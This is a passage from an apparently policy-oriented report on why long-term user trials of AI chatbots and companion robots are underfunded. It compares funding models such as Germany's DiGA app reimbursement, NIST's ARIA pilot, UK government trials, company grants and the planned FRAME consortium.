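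Reuel and colleagues found that developers report least where bad findings could damage their reputation or bring regulatory trouble. The clearest example is environmental reporting, which they scored from 0 to 3 for how much detail developers gave about energy use and emissions. The average fell from 2.25 for the four models in their data released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. Different companies release models in different quarters, which could explain part of the fall, but reporting also declined within individual companies. Some developers left out details they had once given, so difficulty is a poor explanation for the omission. One interviewee said companies "don't want to make themselves look bad". A finding that a chatbot makes its heaviest users lonelier would probably be at least as unwelcome.

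Even when companies pay for trials, their choice of outcome affects how much anyone learns. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* analysed trials published from 2013 to 2015. In company-funded drug trials with surrogate outcomes, the odds of a favourable result were 4.1 times as high with the treatment as with the comparison. In trials funded by nonprofit organisations, they were 1.7 times as high. Drug trials that measured clinical outcomes directly showed no such gap between funders. Companies may have been testing more promising drugs, but that would not easily explain why the gap appeared only with surrogate outcomes. If AI trials followed a similar pattern, company-funded ones would look best on surrogate outcomes such as engagement or mood after a week.

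### Trials that pay off late

A manager who approves a three-year trial pays for it from this year's budget, and may have changed jobs by the time anyone can use the result. It is hard to measure how much this discourages slow research, because nobody keeps a list of trials that companies decided not to run. Cancer research offers an indirect way to estimate the effect. Trials of drugs for late-stage cancer tend to be short, because researchers can soon see whether patients are living longer. Trials of drugs for early-stage cancer, or of cancer prevention, take much longer.

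In *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) used this difference to study how companies choose what to develop. They found less investment in drugs for patient groups whose treatments take longer to reach the market. Drugs for early-stage disease could also be scarce because they are harder to invent. But Budish and colleagues conclude from several sources of evidence that private investment is distorted away from long projects, and that the years of life at stake are worth a great deal.

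They point to two possible causes, short-termism and the fixed length of patents. Suppose a drug would earn $100 million a year under patent, and the patent has 20 years left when the trial begins. A three-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales, worth $1.7 billion, while a 15-year trial leaves five years, worth $500 million. If the company also discounts future income by 10% a year, the drug is worth about $600 million today with the shorter trial and about $90 million with the longer one. Patients would keep benefiting from the drug after its patent expired, but the company doesn't count those benefits.

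*Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* reports that industry funded 75% of the trials it covered. Two-thirds of the trials took place in palliative care. Only a third used overall survival as the main outcome, and very few used quality of life, even though improving it is a central purpose of palliative care.

*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, about cancer trials in the least developed countries, presents its data as evidence against the idea that companies avoid conditions with long survival. Drug companies there mainly sponsored trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer. Survival is much better for three of these than for stomach or liver cancer, which received less attention. This evidence is weak, because breast and prostate cancer are also very common, which makes them a large market. A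 fairer test would compare early and late stages of the same cancer.

Chatbot companies don't depend on patents in the same way, but a short product life could have a similar effect. If a company replaces its model after 18 months, a year-long trial leaves six months to use the results for that model. The pressure against slow trials could be stronger than in medicine, because drug companies generally have to run trials before selling a drug, while the maker of a general chatbot can skip them. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is for AI, and we can't infer it from the cancer data.

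Budish and colleagues analyse surrogate outcomes, targeted research subsidies and patent changes as possible remedies. Using surrogates would still require paying for slow trials, because researchers must first run many trials to validate one, as *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* points out.

### The case against spending more

The most obvious objection to funding user trials is that AI changes too fast. By the time researchers publish a trial, the company may no longer sell the model they tested, and a newer one might produce a different result. On this view, money is better spent on tests that a developer can repeat with every release.

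This is a strong argument against spending a year to find out whether one version is slightly better than another, but a weaker one against trials of features that many versions share. If flattery makes people less willing to apologise, it will probably do so whichever model produces it, because people change much more slowly than models. Ibrahim and colleagues add in their paper on interactive evaluations that once an experiment has linked a model's behaviour to an effect on people, developers can test new models for that behaviour cheaply. The argument is also weaker for physical products, which change more slowly. Researchers published trials of the robotic seal PARO in 2017 and again in 2026.

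Another objection is that the effects are too small to be worth the money. The four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots, for example, found no difference in emotional health, and its results make a sizeable one unlikely. Repeating it would be poor value, because hardly any plausible result would change what a company or government should do. By the same reasoning, other trials can be worth funding. Nobody has good evidence about a year of heavy use, or about whether a robot gives people with dementia more say over their day, and the answers could change what care homes buy. A tiny average effect also doesn't rule out serious harm to a few users.

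Defenders of the market would say that customers already run the test that matters. People can cancel their subscription to a chatbot they find useless, and they know their own needs better than a researcher does. Reiter criticizes benchmarks but accepts that people can and will choose a model according to their own requirements. Customer choice works well for faults that users can notice, such as slow replies or a robot that mishears them, and it costs the public nothing.

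It works badly when users can't tell whether they have benefited. Walker and colleagues found that students often enjoyed learning more when they used AI, but didn't learn more. In some studies, students rated AI feedback as more useful, motivating and clear than teachers' feedback, though they learned similar amounts from both. A student who trusted her own experience would think the AI was the better teacher. It is even harder to judge whether a chatbot has made a user less lonely after a year, because nobody can see how lonely she would have been without it. The customer may also be someone other than the user, such as a health programme or a daughter who buys a robot for her mother, so the person who decides whether to cancel never uses the product.

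More money could also produce more bad research. Most of the 201 recent causal studies in education did not meet the Stanford reviewers' standard, so funding another 200 like them would add little. This is a good reason to pay for a few large, well-designed trials instead of many small ones, but it doesn't show that total funding is already high enough, especially for long trials, which cost more.

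The hardest objection to answer is that companies already test their products on users all the time but don't publish the results. A large company can run an A/B test on more people than took part in all the published chatbot trials combined. Companies also pay for user experience research, which Chowdhury and Kumar describe as an industry with established methods. If all of this counted, user testing might be one of the best-funded kinds of evaluation.

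Companies may well fund enough tests of what people like, click on and come back to, since the results help them sell. Independent, published trials of effects that take months to appear seem likely to be underfunded, because many buyers could use the results but no single buyer or seller has much reason to pay for them. Private tests don't fill this gap, since a state official can't learn from an A/B test of return visits whether a robot relieves loneliness. Companies could provide better evidence on underfunding by disclosing how many of their user tests measure anything beyond ratings and use, how long those tests last, and what they cost.

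## Who pays for user trials, and which arrangements work?

Governments, companies and charities have tried several ways of paying for the trials that the market neglects. Germany's arrangement is the most informative because it makes a company's income depend on a trial and has run long enough to produce results.

### Payment before proof

Since 2020, German doctors and psychotherapists have been able to prescribe certain apps, known as DiGA ("digital health applications"), which statutory health insurance pays for. The apps are medical devices that treat or monitor conditions such as depression, tinnitus and back pain. By the end of 2025, patients had activated them about 1.6 million times at a cost of roughly €400 million, according to the yearly report to parliament by the national association of statutory health insurers (GKV-Spitzenverband, 2026).

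A company applies to BfArM, the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices, which has three months to decide. An app with a completed trial can get a permanent listing. A low-risk app without one can get a provisional listing for 12 months, which the regulator can extend to 24, and insurers pay for the app in the meantime. To qualify for a provisional listing, the company has to analyse early data from people using the app and submit a plan for a trial. If the company can't then prove a benefit, the app is supposed to come off the list.

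Many applications don't get that far. By December 2024, 138 had been withdrawn or rejected, according to BfArM's president, Broich (2025), in *Digital Health Applications*. In about a third of these, the main problem was the early data. Some companies had tried to use data from five or nine people to show that their product improved care, and some had tested a different product from the one they wanted to list.

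GKV-Spitzenverband's report shows what happened to the 74 apps that got in:

| Position at the end of 2025 | Number of apps |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| Provisional at first, later permanent | 34 |
| Provisional and still gathering evidence | 10 |
| Provisional at first, later removed | 16 |

Of the 50 provisional apps with a final outcome, 34 (68%) became permanent, although about one in five of those had to accept a narrower use than the company had wanted. The other 16 lost their place, which is a high enough failure rate for companies to take the trial seriously.

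Removal doesn't always mean that a trial found no benefit. Of the 11 apps removed by June 2025, six lacked evidence of a benefit, one came from a company that couldn't complete its study, and four were removed at their companies' request (Sippli, Deckert and colleagues, 2025, *Healthcare effects and evidence robustness of reimbursable digital health applications in Germany*). A company might ask for removal because its trial went badly or because it ran out of money.

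### Autonomy counts, but companies rarely test it

The law accepts two kinds of benefit, which it calls positive healthcare effects. Medical benefits are better health, a shorter illness, longer survival and better quality of life. The other kind covers improvements in how care works for the patient. Broich lists nine, including patient autonomy, health literacy, safety, easier access to care, coping with an illness in everyday life, and less effort for patients and their relatives.

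For a low-risk app, either kind is enough, so a company could earn a permanent listing by showing that its app gives patients more autonomy, even if their symptoms stay the same. This rule is unusually favourable to autonomy, which most of the trials of chatbots and robots ignored.

Companies have rarely used this opportunity. Sippli and colleagues reviewed all 23 approval studies available in March 2024, which covered 21 apps. Thirteen of the studies had main outcomes related to mental health, and only one of the 23 addressed any of the nine improvements in care. *Digital transformation in healthcare to strengthen patient autonomy* cites studies in which such apps increased people's sense of autonomy, especially in mental illness, pain disorders and chronic disease. But that evidence is about how autonomous patients feel, and companies have seldom relied on it for approval.

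The likely reason is that a company whose income depends on one outcome will choose one that has a familiar questionnaire and a good chance of improving. Depression has several such questionnaires. A company that chose autonomy would first have to persuade the regulator that it was measuring the right thing. BfArM could make autonomy a less risky choice by naming acceptable measures of it and the smallest change it would count as a benefit.

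### Why the comparisons are weak

Every app on the list has either completed a randomised controlled trial or planned one, according to Broich. The manufacturers' association, SVDGV, emphasises this in its *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026), and it is a real achievement. No comparable rule has produced dozens of randomised trials of general chatbots.

All 23 studies in Sippli and colleagues' review reported significant effects of medium to large size, but the reviewers found a high risk of bias in how 21 of them measured outcomes and in how 15 dealt with missing data. On average, 21.7% of people with the app dropped out, compared with 11.8% of those without it. The consistently good results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the review covered only apps that had won permanent approval, which excluded any app whose trial failed.

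*Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications (DiGAs)* (Zapp, Mielitz and colleagues, 2026) brings together 16 publications on the subject, which report much the same faults. In one set of 36 studies, 22 compared people using the app with people on a waiting list. In a set of 39 trials, only six had an active comparison group, and 29 either let participants know which group they were in or didn't report whether they had. Most trials then asked participants to rate their own health, so gratitude or disappointment about their group could have affected the answers.

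The rules encourage this design. A company has to show that using its app is better than ordinary care without it, and it chooses the outcome and the comparison itself. For a new drug, a German committee of doctors, hospitals and insurers decides what the drug must be compared with and which outcomes matter.

Suppose an app for anxiety has an effect of d = 0.7 compared with a waiting list, but only 0.2 compared with a free website offering similar exercises. With 90% power, the company needs 86 people for the comparison with the waiting list and about 1,050 for the comparison with the website. The larger trial would cost far more, would be more likely to disappoint, and would probably earn the company nothing extra. Sippli and colleagues note that an app's price doesn't depend on the size of its benefit. The insurers' own tables support this, since the 40 listed apps with negotiated prices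 are all priced between €185 and €260.

Zapp and colleagues discuss one remedy, a placebo app that would look like treatment but leave out the part that is supposed to work. It would serve the same purpose as a companion robot that talks only about the weather. People may recognize a placebo app more easily than a sugar pill, so researchers would need to ask them at the end which version they thought they had.

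### Who carries the risk?

For the first year, a company sets its own price. These prices have ranged from €119 to €2,077, with an average of €544, usually for 90 days of use. A negotiated price applies from the thirteenth month and has averaged €227 so far.

GKV-Spitzenverband calculates that insurers have paid €56 million more in these first years than they would have at negotiated prices. Companies keep this money even if the app turns out not to work. How much each company gets depends on its app's sales. Split equally among the 74 apps, the money would come to about €760,000 each, enough for a substantial trial. Among the apps later removed, insurers' first-year spending ranged from almost nothing for My Dose Coach to €2.06 million for orthopy, an app for knee injuries. An app for an uncommon illness therefore gets little help with its trial, while a heavily marketed one may get several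 times what its trial costs.

Delay also costs insurers money, because apps spend an average of 20 months on provisional listing. The negotiated price applies only retrospectively, so insurers keep paying the company's price and claim the difference back later. By the end of 2025 they had advanced another €63 million this way, and nine companies had reported that they couldn't pay their debts.

The worst case is sinCephalea, a migraine-prevention app that joined the list in October 2022. BfArM removed it after 24 months, judging that the company had not shown a benefit. A court ordered BfArM to put the app back while the company's lawsuit continued, and insurers kept paying €690 each time. The company became insolvent in February 2025, and more than €10 million in possible refunds will probably never be paid. The app came off the list in January 2026, after another court decision.

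The losses on failed apps are moderate. Insurers spent about €7.5 million on the removed apps in their first years, which is 2% of all spending on DiGA. More than €25 million in refunds for removed apps is also at risk. If insurers lost all of it, their total loss would be about 8% of DiGA spending. That could be a fair price for learning which apps work, if the trials were good enough to show it.

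GKV-Spitzenverband wants to abolish provisional listing and apply negotiated prices from the first day. The association represents the organisations that pay, so it has an interest in both changes, but its complaint about prices seems justified. Abolishing provisional listing is riskier. Since March 2024 Germany has also accepted some higher-risk apps, but only with a finished trial. By May 2025, 27 new applications had arrived, none of them for one of these higher-risk apps. Broich thinks the demand for complete evidence is probably one reason, along with other regulatory hurdles. But two of the six apps that joined the list in 2025 had proof from the start, so some companies can meet that demand.

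Germany could instead separate paying for the app from paying for the trial. Insurers would pay a price close to the negotiated one from the start, and a public fund would contribute to the trial if the company let someone else choose the outcome and the comparison. Companies received €56 million on top of negotiated prices, so such a fund may not need to cost more than the present system.

### Governments that run their own tests

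A government can also pay for the research directly and keep control of the research question. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried this in a pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven AI applications. NIST tested them with fixed prompts, with people trying to make them misbehave, and through what it calls field testing, in which people used them for ordinary tasks.

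The field testers had three tasks: to find out about a television series without learning the ending, to plan a meal that suited their diet, and to plan a trip. They could exchange as many messages as they liked. Afterwards they rated how helpful and accurate the information was, whether they trusted the application, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Seven annotators also judged 508 conversations from the various tests.

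Some example scores in the full report, NIST (2025), show why it was worth including ordinary users. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application doesn't do its job reliably. One meal planner scored 6.30 with fixed prompts but 2.80 in field testing. The fixed prompts included a request for hamburgers, "the more raw, the better", which few people planning a family dinner would make. An application for avoiding spoilers scored 2.29 with fixed prompts but 4.29 in field testing. These examples include only one application per task, so they can't show which kind of test generally gives higher risk scores.

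ARIA's field tests were much closer to a usability study than to a trial of wellbeing. They recorded people's impressions straight after a task, and nobody did the same task without the application. The example scores identify products only by letter, so buyers can't use them to choose one. That fits the programme's purpose, as GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* explains that ARIA is not a certification scheme and is meant to inform later standards. Companies take part voluntarily, and those with the most to hide are presumably the least likely to volunteer.

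NIST's more recent work helps other organisations run their own tests. Its publication list includes an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* dated 18 September 2026. A month earlier, the agency had asked for comments on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing customised assessments. Such guidance is useful to a hospital or school district that already intends to run a study, but it doesn't provide funding or a reason to share the results.

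The UK AI Security Institute has come closer to providing what is missing. Its researchers helped to run the trials of personal advice and of warm and cold chatbots, and published results that would not help a company sell its product. Government researchers are free to report that a product makes no difference, and to study features that many companies' chatbots share. But this arrangement depends on one government's continuing interest, and a security institute has little reason to study whether a robot gives care home residents more say over their day.

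### What grants pay for

In 2026 Anthropic announced $5 million for independent research into how AI affects users' wellbeing. Besides money, grantees receive technical help and access to the company's models. They publish what they build so that any developer can use it. Applications closed on 21 September, and the company planned to tell applicants by 5 October whether it wanted a full proposal.

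The programme funds evaluations and benchmarks of how models behave, not user trials. At the pay rates in Google DeepMind's personalisation trial, five million dollars would pay the participants in about 20 five-day trials, each large enough to detect an effect of d = 0.10.

Anthropic's choice is defensible because developers can reuse a good benchmark for years, and open ones help companies that could not afford to build their own. But the grants would be more useful if part of the money funded research on how well the scores predict what happens to users. For example, a grantee with a new test of whether chatbots encourage dependence could randomly assign people a high-scoring or low-scoring chatbot and see which group became more dependent.

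Charitable foundations are well suited to fund trials that might produce unwelcome results, because they have no product to protect. The Agency Fund supported the Mindsurf trial in Mexico, which is a good example. But larger funding calls that mention wellbeing may not cover user trials. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, expected to give $10–30 million through a 2026 call on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI. According to ASU's *Funding Opportunity*, a notice to researchers at Arizona State University, the call was for work on how health funding should change, how poorer countries can adapt to lost jobs, and how AI-enabled medical advances can reach people who lack care. None of the examples in the notice is a trial of an AI product with its users.

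A funder may well be right that those subjects matter more than chatbots. But the call shows why the size of a grant programme is a poor guide to how many trials it will produce. To find that number, someone would have to count the studies that follow people over time.

### Sharing the cost

The ten state health programmes considering companion robots could split the bill for a trial and pay $89,000 each, far less than the $300,000 that each stood to save on average. Even if only three states shared the cost, each would save slightly more than it paid, on average. They lack an organisation to bring them together and run the trial.

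The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, aims to be such an organisation for AI systems. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes how it is meant to work. Schwartz led NIST's ARIA programme and Waters was on its team (NIST, *ARIA Program Overview*). FRAME adopts ARIA's idea of watching people use AI for realistic tasks.

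Sponsoring organisations would bring a question and help to design the tasks. A transport company, for example, might want to know which steps in routing and customer notification AI can handle without a dispatcher. Panels of participants, eventually numbering thousands, would work through the tasks remotely with commercial AI systems. They would report when they got confused, corrected the system, worked around it or gave up. FRAME would log what they did and test the systems on the same tasks using scripted conversations, to see how far the two sets of results differ.

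A "metrics hub" would turn the findings into indicators that organisations can compare. These would cover use (such as how often people abandon a system), extra work, differences between groups of users, early signs of harm, value to the organisation, and slower changes in how people find information or defer to AI. FRAME is still building these facilities, so the paper offers a promising design but no results yet.

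A standing panel would remove much of the cost of starting each study from scratch, and FRAME could collect its own records without asking developers for theirs. But the plan limits what FRAME could learn about wellbeing. Participants would do set tasks, some of them harmless substitutes for risky situations, and FRAME doesn't intend to measure individual participants because it is testing the AI system. This protects people's privacy, but a study of loneliness has to measure the same people before and after. FRAME would need a separate kind of study for that, with appropriate consent.

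FRAME would also compromise on how it shares results, making some headline indicators public while sponsors could get more detailed views suited to their own uses. The private detail gives an organisation a reason to sponsor a study instead of waiting for another to do it. But a small care provider that can't afford to sponsor one may need that detail, such as how people over 80 got on. FRAME could publish everything after a year, so sponsors would still see the detail first.

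### Independence, and who holds the data

These arrangements give control to different people.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the question | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| German health apps | Insurers, through the price | The company, within the rules | Everyone, after a delay |
| NIST's ARIA pilot | US government | NIST | Everyone, with products unnamed in the example scores |
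| UK AI Security Institute trials | UK government | The researchers | Everyone |
| Anthropic's grants | Anthropic | Grantees, within the company's theme | Everyone |
| FRAME (planned) | Sponsors | Sponsors and FRAME | Everyone for headlines, sponsors for detail |

A funder influences results by choosing what kind of study to pay for. Even a researcher with complete freedom to publish a benchmark can't report that a chatbot made its users lonelier, because the benchmark doesn't involve users. Anthropic's grants do well on the usual test of independence, which is whether the funder can block publication, but that test doesn't cover the choice of study.

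In Germany insurers provide the money, but the company designs the trial and chooses the comparison. Disclosure rules partly offset this control. Companies must enter each trial in a public register and publish the full results, and Sippli and colleagues found study plans for 11 apps that readers could compare with the eventual reports. But publication can be slow. Of the 33 apps with permanent approval in March 2024, 12 had no published approval study yet and were still within the 12 months that companies are allowed. Patients were already using them on prescription. BfArM also keeps its assessments of the studies private, though publishing them would cost very little, and outsiders therefore can't tell how it weighs a waiting-list comparison or a high dropout rate.

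Records of use are harder for outsiders to get than money. Even German insurers, who pay for every activation, send only totals to their association, GKV-Spitzenverband, so it can't tell whether one person used several apps, or link an app to a patient's diagnosis. It can see that Oviva Direkt, a weight-loss app, accounted for 44% of activations in 2025, but not whether its users lost weight.

A 2024 German law is meant to provide more information. Under draft rules, from April 2027 companies would regularly send BfArM figures on how long and how often people use each app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their health. BfArM would publish the results, and part of each app's price would depend on its success. Insurers and manufacturers both oppose this, though they disagree about almost everything else. *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen (DiGA) nach § 33a SGB V* (2025), a joint letter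 from Bitkom, BVMed and other associations, objects to the bureaucracy, and GKV-Spitzenverband adds that nobody would learn anything from the figures.

They are right about the prices but probably wrong about the information. Without a comparison group, health ratings can't show that an app works, and tying prices to those ratings would encourage companies to recruit patients who are likely to recover anyway. But published figures could provide a good reason for a new trial by showing that most patients abandon an app after a week, or that its users in everyday care are much older than the people in its trial.

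For general chatbots, the most useful access would let outside researchers help run experiments as well as read records. A company could randomly give some consenting users a version that flatters them less for six months, while a university team chose the questionnaires, analysed the answers and kept the right to publish. The company would pay for little beyond its staff's time. It would have to accept that the team might find something embarrassing, so the agreement needs to settle the terms of publication before anyone sees the data.

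### Should a claim of benefit require a trial?

Germany requires evidence before insurers will pay for an app permanently, but this rule doesn't stop companies from claiming a benefit earlier. GKV-Spitzenverband complains that companies advertise provisionally listed apps as having "clinically confirmed" effectiveness before the regulator has finished assessing them. Other companies feature patients whose results are far better than the average in trials. The association wants Germany to hold these claims to the standard its courts apply to medicines, which requires companies to be able to support health claims with established scientific evidence.

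A similar rule for companion robots and chatbots could match the evidence required to the company's claim. A demonstration would be enough for "starts conversations and reminds you about your tablets", but "reduces loneliness" would require a randomised trial. The company would also have to report the average change, not just the share of users who felt better.

Under such a rule, a large company could run several trials and advertise the best. Public registration of every trial would help with this. A small company with a good product might be unable to afford a trial. Provisional permission with a deadline would help, but Germany's experience suggests that the deadline has to be firm and that the company shouldn't earn more while it delays. The regulator would also have to specify the comparison, or companies would compare their robots with no intervention at all.

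A company could avoid the rule by making no claims about its product. Many people turn to general chatbots for comfort and advice although the makers don't sell them as treatments, and a law about claims would not cover those products. Public buyers have more influence over them than advertising regulators do. A health programme that pays for a robot, or a school district that buys a chatbot for its pupils, can make a published trial a condition of the contract, whatever the company claims.
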